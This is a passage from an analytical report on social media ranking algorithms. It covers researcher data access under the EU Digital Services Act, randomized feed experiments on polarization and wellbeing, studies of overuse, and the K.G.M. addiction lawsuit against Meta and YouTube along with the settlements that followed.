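Luo, Yao and Zhang could compare what the system recommended with what people watched because they had the platform's detailed records. Researchers without such access can request data from the largest platforms under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. ANCOM, the Romanian regulator, describes two routes in *Researchers’ access to data*. Article 40(12) covers public data, such as posts anyone can view, and is also open to researchers at non-profit organizations. Article 40(4) covers a platform's internal data and is open only to researchers whom a regulator has vetted.

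Public data help less with questions about ranking, because they show what people posted but not what the system recommended to each user. They can also be incomplete. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what audit accounts had seen on TikTok and Instagram with what the platforms' research tools returned months later. Posts that users or moderators had since removed were no longer available, and harmful posts are especially likely to be removed. Article 40(12) may also help auditors use automated accounts. TikTok's terms prohibit these accounts, but Pecher and colleagues argue that the article permits them for research on risks to society.

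To use Article 40(4), researchers must belong to a research institution, study risks covered by the law and publish their results free of charge, according to guidance from the European Commission (2025). They must also show that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides whether they qualify, and for TikTok that is the Irish regulator.

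This route opened on 28 October 2025 and has been slow. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a team describes applying for TikTok data that day. Its application was rejected on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later, for failing five of seven conditions. Among other things, the team hadn't sufficiently proved its independence or its data security, although two of its members had taken part in a trial of the process.

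Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that, according to a Commission official, no researcher had yet obtained access.

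## Measuring whether the ranking changes opinions and feelings

When a user says she doesn't want to see a post, researchers learn what she thinks of the post, but not how it affected her. She may dislike a post and forget it within a minute, or enjoy a feed that leaves her angrier at her political opponents. To find out whether a ranking changes people, researchers have to give different rankings to randomly chosen groups and later compare the groups' opinions and feelings.

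### Two ways to change a feed

One design uses a platform's own setting for switching between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed. Researchers assign some users to each, then survey everyone some weeks later. This tests the real system, including parts that nobody outside the company understands. But switching on X's ranked feed changes both which posts appear and their order, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't test a ranking that the platform doesn't offer.

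The other design uses a browser extension to rearrange the feed before it appears on the screen. Researchers can isolate the effect of one kind of post by moving only those posts, and they can test rankings that no company has adopted. However, these extensions work on computers, while most people read social media on their phones. And if people grow friendlier when an extension hides hostile posts, researchers learn how those posts affect readers but not how many of them the platform's own ranking adds. To measure that, they need to compare the ranked feed with a newest-first one, as Milli and her co-authors did on Twitter, where the ranked feed was more hostile.

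Both designs change the feeds of only a few people. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, politicians and journalists might write different posts, and neither design would detect that.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known test of the switch took place during the 2020 American election, when academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first one for some Facebook and Instagram users. Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political posts, but Guess and colleagues detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization.

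Polarization here mostly means affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters rather than disagreement about policy. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", which asks people to rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three companion experiments that limited reshared posts, lowered the rank of like-minded sources or removed political ads, none of which changed polarization either.

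In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had emergency measures in place around the election, so people in the ranked group were not using Facebook's normal algorithm. If the measures held back the posts most likely to change minds, the two feeds would have had more similar effects than usual, and the same experiment in an ordinary month might have found a difference.

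Guess and his co-authors stood by their findings. Random assignment supports them up to a point. Both groups used the platform during the same weeks, so the comparison is fair for the algorithm Meta was running at the time, but it can't show the effects of the normal algorithm. The experiment also removed the ranking from people who were already used to it, which may not have the opposite effect of introducing it.

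### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of both turning the ranking on and turning it off, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the ranked "For you" feed and a newest-first "Following" feed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the feeds for about seven weeks. Participants earned $2.50 for using the assigned feed and completing the final survey. Of the 4,965 who did so, 24 percent had been using the newest-first feed before the study and 76 percent the ranked feed.

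The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once. Among the 1,206 people who started on newest-first, they compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed, they compared those who switched to newest-first with those who stayed.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the ranking on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
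| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

Chance could easily explain every figure in the right-hand column, but it is an unlikely explanation for those in the left-hand column. The left-hand estimates are still imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the Trump question runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the true shift could be barely noticeable or quite large. A combined index of all the policy and news questions, which is more reliable than any single question, moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21.

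Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people supported, how they felt about the two parties or how satisfied they were with their lives.

Switching the ranking off had no detectable effect, and a small sample doesn't explain this, because that experiment had three times as many participants as the one that switched the ranking on. The combined index moved by 0.02 SD, and the reported P value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. That interval excludes −0.12, the change expected if switching the ranking off simply undid the effect of switching it on.

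### Why switching off may not undo switching on

The researchers suggest that people keep following accounts they found through the ranked feed. Suppose a user turns on "For you" in July and starts following a conservative activist she finds there. If she goes back to the newest-first feed in September, she will still see his posts. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years did most of this following long ago, so turning the ranking off removes little of what influenced her.

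To check this, Gauthier and colleagues looked at the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who agreed to share their usernames. People who had switched the ranking on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists. If these people went back to newest-first, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their feeds would be 9 percentage points (60 percent) higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Before the experiment, the two groups' newest-first feeds had not differed in this way.

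This is good evidence that a ranking can change even a newest-first feed, which makes that feed a less independent baseline. But it doesn't prove that the followed accounts caused the difference between switching on and switching off. No participant switched the ranking on and then off again, so the conclusion depends on comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study. Those on newest-first were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more. The researchers found the same pattern after adjusting for differences like these, but they say they couldn't adjust for personality. People who want control over what they read might both choose newest-first and react more strongly to losing that control.

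The explanation may also account for the results on Facebook and Instagram, where researchers only switched the ranking off. It would be more convincing if someone assigned new users to one feed or the other from their first day.

The shift in opinion also may not have come only from conservative posts. They made up 17.1 percent of the ranked feed and 14.6 percent of the newest-first feed. The share of posts by news organizations differed much more, at 11.3 percent of the ranked feed and 26.7 percent of the newest-first feed. Some people may have changed their views because they saw less news. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

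Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, offers an explanation that doesn't require X to have had any political intention. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), a collection of expert comments, he argues that the algorithm promoted engaging posts, which on X in 2023 happened to be more conservative. The posts in the ranked feed did have nearly five times as many likes on average. The same algorithm might push opinion the other way in another country or another year.

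### When people don't use the feed they were assigned

About 85 percent of the participants in Gauthier's study said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The rest used it less often, which made the two groups more alike and shrank the measured effect.

Suppose 100 people receive instructions to use the ranked feed and 85 do so, while 100 others receive instructions to use newest-first and 15 use the ranked feed anyway. The groups then differ by only 70 ranked-feed users per 100 people. If using the ranked feed makes someone 10 percentage points more likely to hold an opinion, the researchers will measure a difference of just 7 points. In general,

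measured effect = effect of using the feed × (share using it in one group − share using it in the other).

Researchers call the left-hand side the intention-to-treat effect. It is the difference between the groups as assigned, including people who ignored their instructions. Anyone who refuses to give up the ranked feed probably likes it more than most people do, so dropping those who refused would leave two groups that differ in more than their feeds.

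Dividing by the difference in use avoids this problem. If 85.38 percent of each group complied, and everyone else used the other feed, the shares using the ranked feed were 85.38 and 14.62 percent. The combined shift of 0.12 SD then becomes

0.12/(0.8538 − 0.1462) = 0.17 SD.

The result describes only people who used a feed because the researchers assigned it to them. It could be quite different for people who would never switch. Gauthier and colleagues made this kind of correction and describe the corrected results as very similar to the originals. A rise from 0.12 to 0.17 is smaller than the margin of error on either side of the original estimate. The correction also can't create an effect where the comparison found none, so imperfect compliance doesn't explain the lack of change when people switched the ranking off.

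The calculation relies on participants' own reports of whether they complied, and some may have lied because the researchers were paying them to use the assigned feed. But among participants who installed software that recorded their feed setting, 89 percent were using the assigned feed, so large-scale lying seems unlikely.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Gauthier's experiment left affective polarization unchanged. Researchers can use a browser extension to test whether a more targeted change to the feed would affect it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. A language model checked each political post for eight such attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation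 between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

The researchers recruited 1,256 American X users for a ten-day study in the summer of 2024. For the first three days, the extension left everyone's feed unchanged. For the following week, it pushed flagged posts far down the feeds of one group. For another group, it added flagged posts from other participants' feeds, choosing ones that fit the reader's politics. Each group had its own control group.

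| Outcome compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, after the study | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while reading (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while reading (0 to 100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

The effects on warmth are statistically fragile, since both intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17). They are more credible because warmth moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, as it should if hostile posts are the cause. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

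Warmth changed by about the same amount in both experiments, even though the extension pushed down 85 posts a day for the average user in one and added only 11 in the other. Attacks that agree with the reader's own side may do more harm than most hostile posts, or a few extra hostile posts near the top of the feed may matter more than many that the reader would have scrolled past. The estimates are also so uncertain that the similarity could be a coincidence.

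The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in short surveys inside the feed. After the study, when people looked back on the week, the researchers found no difference in their emotions. Warmth toward the other party still differed the day after, but nobody measured it a month later.

Piccardi and colleagues also looked for changes in posting, liking, sharing and time on X, and found none large enough to rule out chance. In an exploratory analysis, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged political posts drew no more than milder ones. A ranking that maximizes engagement might therefore increase hostility mainly by showing people more politics in general. The results may not apply to people who see little politics, because the study included only users whose feeds were at least 5 percent political.

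### Five alternative rankings over six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the same approach on a larger scale. Stray and his co-authors held a competition for rankings that might improve relations between political opponents, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, they tested the five rankings in an experiment with 9,386 Americans, including a control group that kept the platforms' usual order. An extension applied the rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X.

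Two of the rankings moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of them also moved down insults and outrage. Another added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum. The remaining two replaced political posts, one with posts that both Democrats and Republicans would probably find valuable and the other with posts that contradict political stereotypes, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.

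| Outcome, average of the five rankings | Change compared with the usual ranking |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 SD |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms, as users reported it | −0.038 SD |
| Wellbeing | No detectable change |
| Time on Facebook (about 5.5 minutes a day) | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on X (about 3 minutes a day) | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit (about 1.8 minutes a day) | −0.20 minutes a day |

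The times cover only computer use, which is why they are so short. The rise of about 10 percent on X is surprising. If X's ranking already kept people on the site as long as possible, any change should reduce their time there. Facebook's results fit that expectation better.

The evidence on polarization is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance. Even if the rankings affected none of them and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one result passed the usual 5 percent significance test. The polarization estimate is a little over twice its standard error, so it passes that test but wouldn't pass a strict correction for ten outcomes. On the feeling thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees, which is significant only at the looser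 10 percent level.

The decline in users' experiences is more than three times its standard error, so it is less likely to be a fluke. The researchers asked whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen something they considered bad for the world. On this measure, the platforms' usual rankings served users slightly better than the alternatives. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that news about the other side may simply be dispiriting, and notes that the team hadn't put the rankings through a cycle of user testing.

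The decline came mostly from the ranking that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. The ranking that moved insults lower reduced polarization by 0.042 SD without a detectable loss of good experiences, so reducing polarization may not require giving up good experiences. But the study was too small to show that the five rankings differed in their effects on polarization, and the best of five results is usually due partly to luck.

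### Feeds that researchers built themselves

Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders run their own feeds, so researchers can control the whole ranking. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment on 2,000 Democrats and Republicans during the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The psychologist William Brady and his team assigned each participant to a feed ranked by predicted engagement, a newest-first feed, or a feed that held back toxic posts and people who post constantly.

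Before the election, moral outrage and political content were about 37 percent more common in the engagement feed than in the newest-first feed, and after the election they were nearly 80 percent more common. People with the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate other users considered toxic posts. But their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly.

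After the election, people with the less toxic feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. That is a better result for users than the Ranking Challenge got, perhaps because Brady's team held back extreme posts instead of adding news. However, the engagement feed was the team's imitation of what X and Meta use, built without their data or years of adjustments, and a company's version might be more enjoyable. Bluesky's users also lean left.

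Researchers in Denmark and Germany gave up realism to get a clearer outcome. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, they first had 500 Americans vote on 72 short arguments about political and social topics. They then asked 1,000 others what they believed about the same topics, showed them feeds of three posts each, and asked again. Half the participants were liberal and half conservative.

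Feeds of posts approved by people who shared the reader's politics left readers' beliefs more polarized and less accurate than any other ranking tested, including a random one. Yet readers rated these feeds as more insightful. Ranking by approval from both sides increased agreement in some cases, and a ranking meant to improve collective judgment made beliefs more accurate.

A survey about individual posts would have missed this harm, because people liked the posts that misled them. But a feed of three posts followed immediately by a question is very different from daily life, where readers see many other sources and have time to forget.

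### Small effects and large populations

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile. Whether that matters depends partly on how many people it reaches. Belén Laspra, a philosopher of science who commented on the X study for Science Media Centre Spain, cites a survey estimate that 21 percent of American adults, or about 54 million people, use X. She adds that journalists and politicians carry debates from X into other media.

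The 5.5-point shift on the Trump investigations applies only to people who moved from newest-first to the ranked feed, so multiplying it by all 54 million users doesn't show that X changed 3 million minds. If 24 percent of all users are on newest-first, as in the study, switching those 13 million people would change about 700,000 minds, with an interval of 100,000 to 1.3 million. This estimate is probably too high, since the study recruited active users and occasional ones see less of the feed. The other 41 million may have changed their views when they first saw the ranked feed, but nobody measured that.

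The Ranking Challenge team offers another argument that small effects matter. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so a drop of 1.5 degrees would undo two and a half years of growth. That sounds impressive largely because the yearly rise is small. Participants rated the two parties about 40 degrees apart on average, and the alternative rankings would close less than a twentieth of that gap.

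The team also expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking. The extension didn't work on people's phones, so much of what they read stayed the same. This weakens the measured effect, much as imperfect compliance does. If half of someone's reading is on a phone, and the effect is proportional to exposure, changing the phone feed as well would double the effect.

Less polarized users might also post less hostile material, but the evidence conflicts. In the 2022 experiment that hid toxic posts, people's writing became less toxic, but Brady's participants didn't change their behaviour over eight weeks. Politicians and journalists have more to gain from adapting to a new ranking than ordinary users do. Facebook's researchers believed that its 2018 change had pushed political parties toward outrage. The opposite change might therefore encourage milder posts, but an experiment with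 a few thousand readers can't test this.

It is unclear whether the effects last. The team notes that one-off attempts to reduce polarization, such as conversations or quizzes, lower it by 5.4 degrees on average but wear off, whereas a ranking works for as long as it stays in place. That is a good reason to think a ranking could maintain its effect, but there is little support for the team's suggestion that the effect might also compound. After months of re-ranking, the thermometer gap had narrowed by 1.5 degrees, while a single week of Piccardi's intervention raised warmth toward the other party by 2.1 degrees. The comparison is rough because the two experiments changed different posts and measured somewhat different things, but it gives no sign that effects build up over time.

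In Gauthier's study, the shift in opinion could plausibly last because participants had followed new accounts. But the final survey came right after the seven weeks, so we don't know whether the shift lasted.

### Whether a changed opinion harms the user

A new opinion may not leave a user worse off, since people also change their minds when they learn something. The experiment doesn't show that a user who comes to care more about inflation and less about health care has made a mistake. Readers inclined to call the shift on X a harm can ask whether they would say the same if it had gone in the liberal direction.

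The experiment compared two feeds, so it shows only that people held more conservative views with the ranked feed than with newest-first. It could equally be that newest-first, with over twice as many posts from news organizations, keeps people more liberal. The comparison can't establish what users would have thought without any influence. On the study's measures that bear most directly on users' interests, people with the ranked feed were no less satisfied with their lives and used X a little more, though more use is weak evidence of benefit.

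Accuracy is easier to judge, because few people want to be wrong. If a feed leaves its readers with less accurate beliefs than a random selection of posts would, as in the Copenhagen experiment, it works against them even though they like it. The engagement feed in Brady's study also worked against its users, by giving them a wrong idea of what others consider acceptable. A user who misjudges her neighbours this way may avoid people she would get on with.

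It is less clear that a ranking works against its users when it makes them angrier. Most people would rather not feel angry, and Piccardi's participants felt less anger when the extension hid hostile posts. But people may reasonably want to know about things that make them angry, and the difference in anger didn't show up after the week was over.

A user might also object to being influenced, whatever the direction, because she never agreed to let a formula designed to increase engagement shape her politics. Newspapers influence their readers too, but readers know which newspaper they are buying. Researchers could test how much users care by telling participants after a study how far opinions moved on average and asking whether they mind. They couldn't tell any one participant that the feed had changed her opinions, because an experiment shows only the difference between groups.

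Much of the harm from affective polarization falls on people other than the user, such as the relatives and colleagues whom the user comes to dislike. Stray and colleagues treat disagreement as a normal part of democracy and worry about it only when it becomes hostility. They also acknowledge research that finds little connection between such hostility and support for violence or undemocratic behaviour.

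A ranking that reduces polarization also changes people's feelings, and some people may not welcome the change. In the Ranking Challenge, participants appear to have grown slightly warmer toward the other party and slightly cooler toward their own. The researchers counted both changes as improvements in their index, but a loyal party member might consider feeling cooler toward their own party a loss.

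## Proving harm from overuse

Many people say they spend more time on their phones than they would like. To prove that a ranking system harms people through overuse, an investigator has to show that they actually use the service more than they want to, that the ranking causes the excess, and that the excess harms them. Studies and lawsuits often establish one of these points and leave the others open.

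A person's overuse can be measured against her own plans:

overuse = actual use − the use she would choose in advance.

Suppose a user of a ranked feed plans to spend 60 minutes a day on it and spends 90. With a newest-first feed, she would plan on 50 and spend 60. The ranking adds 30 minutes to her daily use but only 20 to her overuse. Counting all 30 as harm would include the ten extra minutes she wants to spend because the ranked feed is better.

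Friends' messages, notifications and endless scrolling also keep people on an app. To separate their effects from those of ranking, researchers would have to vary each one independently. The invented figures below show daily overuse in four groups of users, each with a different combination of ranking and scrolling.

| Feed | Endless scrolling | Stops after 30 posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
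| Newest first | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |

Here the ranking adds 20 minutes of overuse when the feed is endless but only 4 when the feed has an end. Because the ranking's effect depends on the rest of the app, an investigator can't report it accurately without describing the rest of the app too.

No large platform appears to have published an experiment like this. The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram and the Chinese sleep campaign are good evidence that ranking can increase use, but neither included a question about how much people had meant to watch.

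### How much use people would rather avoid

The best estimate of overuse comes from Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song's *Digital Addiction* (2022). In the spring of 2020, they had about 2,000 American adults install an app that recorded how they used their Android phones. The economists focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up about two and a half hours of the average participant's day.

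Some participants could use the app to set themselves daily time limits, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to do this. Someone who always uses her phone as much as she intends has no reason to set a limit that will stop her, so a drop in use is evidence of a self-control problem. Over twelve weeks, having this option reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.

The researchers also offered a randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. These people cut it by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less now apparently makes people want them less later, which economists call habit formation.

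Combining the two results in a model of habit and temptation, Allcott and his co-authors estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of the use of these apps. A rough calculation shows why this is about twice the effect of the limits. If the after-effects of the payments kept shrinking at the same rate, they would add up to

19/(1 − 12/19) = 52 minutes,

almost as much as the original 56. A lasting reduction in temptation that initially saved 22 minutes a day would therefore eventually save about

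22 × (56 + 52)/56 = 42 minutes,

which is not far from 31 percent of two and a half hours.

The 31 percent is a share of time, so it doesn't mean that nearly a third of users are addicted. It also depends on the model, whereas the 16 percent comes directly from the experiment. The participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use and took part in the first months of the pandemic, when many had little else to do. Even so, people who chose their own limits used their phones noticeably less, which is hard to reconcile with the view that all use reflects what people want.

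The experiment can't show how much of the excess use comes from ranking, because it counted an hour of reading recommended posts the same as an hour of messaging a sister, and it included web browsers, which have no feed. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective side explains how a ranking could exploit weak self-control, but nobody has yet measured how much of the 31 percent is due to ranking.

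### What happens to people's mood when they stop

Researchers test whether social media harms its users by paying people to stop using it. The largest such study is *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, who worked with Meta before the 2020 American election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for pay. A randomly chosen group earned $150 for staying off for six weeks, and the control group earned $25 for staying off for only the first week. Near the end of the six weeks, both groups reported how often they had recently felt happy, depressed or anxious.

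An index of these answers improved by 0.060 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and by 0.041 among people who left Instagram. The Facebook improvement is enough to move a typical person to about the 52nd percentile. In an exploratory analysis, the improvement came mainly from people over 35 in the Facebook group and from women under 25 in the Instagram group.

Participants knew whether they had quit, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. Meta raised a similar objection to a study of its own. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to court filings, Meta had ended an internal project after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said the study's method was flawed. Expectations can bias this kind of research, but they don't obviously explain why the improvement among people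 who quit Instagram came mainly from young women.

Removing an app takes away friends' news and event invitations as well as the ranking, so the ranking's own effect could be much smaller than 0.06 SD, or larger if people also lose something they value by quitting. The experiments that changed only the ranking, on X and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, detected no change in life satisfaction or wellbeing, but they could easily have missed a small one.

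### The dispute over teenagers

Neither of Allcott's experiments included children, who are at the centre of the public argument. Most research on children is correlational. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Even this may overstate the effect of technology, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones for company.

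Experiments haven't settled whether overusing social media harms mental health. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them in a 2024 review and found an average effect that he couldn't distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media has harmed a generation, objected that the average mixes long experiments with ones lasting a few days, in which people may mostly feel the discomfort of stopping. They found more consistent benefits when people cut back for at least two weeks. But they chose the two-week cutoff after seeing the results, and many of the participants were university students rather than younger teenagers.

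Critics also dispute the word "addiction". The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual doesn't list an addiction to social media. The World Health Organization recognizes a gaming disorder, which requires a loss of control that seriously disrupts a person's life, normally for at least a year. Questionnaires about social media often use looser criteria, such as how often people think about it. Liam Satchell and colleagues rewrote one such questionnaire to ask about spending time with friends in person, and more than two-thirds of respondents qualified as addicted to their friends. Proving overuse doesn't require a diagnosis, though, because someone without any disorder can still lose 40 minutes a day that she would rather have spent otherwise.

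The main reply to the small correlations is that an average can hide harm to a vulnerable minority. Suppose that 50 of a school's 1,000 pupils use social media very heavily, and that this doubles their risk of depression from 10 to 20 percent. Ten of them are depressed instead of five. Across the whole school, the correlation between heavy use and depression is only 0.07, and heavy use explains 0.5 percent of the variation in depression. A result as small as Orben and Przybylski's is therefore compatible with serious harm to a few people.

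It is also consistent with no one being harmed, so those who make this reply still need to find the vulnerable users. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) tried to do this in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*. They questioned 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46 percent tended to feel slightly better, 44 percent felt no different and 10 percent felt worse. The study was very small and short, but the researchers analyzed each person separately. An experiment would be more convincing if researchers named the group they expected to suffer, such as girls who already have an eating disorder, before they changed anyone's feed.

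### The case of K.G.M.

Courts have to decide whether individuals were harmed. A 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. brought the first lawsuit over social media addiction to reach an American jury. She said she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and that compulsive use had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

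Her lawyers had to get around Section 230, an American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so they argued that the design of the apps had harmed her, whatever she saw on them. A girl who stays up until three every night watching harmless kitten videos still loses sleep. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, the lawyers focused on endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the algorithm's amplification of content.

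Meta replied that any harm came from content. In a ruling before the trial, the Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) allowed Meta to make this argument to the jury, but found enough evidence for a jury to find that features drawing K.G.M. into compulsive viewing had been a "substantial factor". In California, that means a factor that contributed more than trivially to the harm, even if it wasn't the only cause.

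The companies also tried to keep out the plaintiffs' scientific witnesses. The *JCCP Sargon Ruling* (2025) lists eleven experts on whether social media can cause such harm at all, including the psychiatrist Anna Lembke and Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer. Judge Carolyn Kuhl let ten of them testify because she considered their methods reliable (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). In this kind of ruling, a judge excludes speculative testimony but doesn't decide whether the experts are right.

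The jury heard from K.G.M., experts and executives including Mark Zuckerberg, and saw internal company documents. Meta argued that her troubles came from her family life and that none of her therapists had named social media as the cause. On 25 March 2026, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. KFI AM 640's *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026) reports that the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70 percent from Meta and 30 percent from YouTube, and found that both had acted with malice. It then added $3 million in punitive damages.

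Judge Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content", according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., says the judge also found that Meta had never adequately warned young users of the harms. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), so a higher court may still reject the theory.

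Critics consider the distinction between design and content a trick. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling*, from the American think tank AEI, objects that the distinction treats a service that carries protected speech as a defective product. The objection is strongest for ranking. Autoplay works the same way whether the next video shows kittens or crash diets, but a ranking affects people largely through the content it picks. The judge repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content, so their verdict is of little help in judging a feed that harms someone through what it shows her.

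### What the verdict proves

The jury also didn't have to separate the ranking from the other features. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube asked whether the company had been negligent in the "design or operation" of the service, whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and whether the company knew or should have known that minors were in danger. A juror who blamed only autoplay and one who blamed only the recommendations could both answer yes. Nobody can observe how K.G.M. would have grown up if Instagram had shown the newest posts first.

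Courts also use a different standard of proof from scientists. In California, a civil plaintiff has to persuade nine of twelve jurors that her claim is more likely true than not. For malice, the *Verdict Form Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* required the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence". Scientists usually test whether chance alone could easily have produced their results, which doesn't measure how likely a claim is to be true. A claim can therefore meet the legal standard and fail the scientific one, or the reverse.

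A calculation that some American courts have used in cases about drugs and chemicals shows how the two kinds of proof can be connected. If an exposure multiplies a person's risk of an illness by r, then among exposed people who have the illness, the share who would not otherwise have it is roughly

(r − 1)/r.

When an exposure doubles the risk of an illness, it accounts for half of the cases among exposed people, so anything above a doubling makes it more likely than not that the exposure caused a given person's illness. If heavy use raised the risk of depression by only 20 percent, it would account for about 17 percent of depression cases among heavy users. A plaintiff drawn at random from those cases would probably lose on these figures alone. But jurors also learn when her symptoms began, what else was happening in her life and whether she improved when she stopped, and these details can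 reasonably change their minds. A design that made a hundred million people very slightly unhappier might still do great harm in total, even though none of them could prove in court that it had harmed them.

Juries also judge what a company knew and whether it took reasonable care. Evidence that staff ignored warnings is highly relevant to negligence, but it doesn't show that the ranking had a larger effect.

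### Settlements after the verdict

Later cases have added little evidence, because most never reached a verdict. A plaintiff known as R.K.C. was due to go to trial in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) reports that R.K.C. settled with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, then dropped the claims against Meta without a settlement. The next Los Angeles trial combined the cases of two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B. It ended on 2 November, soon after jury selection began, when Snap became the last of the four companies to settle, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. The first school district chosen for trial also settled with all the companies.

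In New Mexico, a jury found Meta liable for harm to children in a case brought by the state, and the combined penalty came to $942 million. Most other states settled with Meta on 26 August. *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) puts the settlement at $17.1 billion, while CNA puts it at up to $18 billion. About $5 billion of it depends on the states reaching similar deals with Meta's competitors. Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers.

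The settlement payments are poor evidence of whether the apps did the damage. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because even a small chance of losing is expensive when many other plaintiffs are waiting. Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites a Bloomberg count of about 9,800 pending cases. Settling them all at $2 million each, the low end of the settlements Bloomberg reported, would cost the companies almost $20 billion.

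The changes to teenagers' accounts could produce better evidence if Meta introduced them in randomly chosen states first. Researchers could then compare the sleep and mood of teenagers in those states with that of teenagers in states that don't have the changes yet. If Meta makes every change everywhere on the same day, the effect will be much harder to separate from whatever else happens that year.

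### The European proceedings

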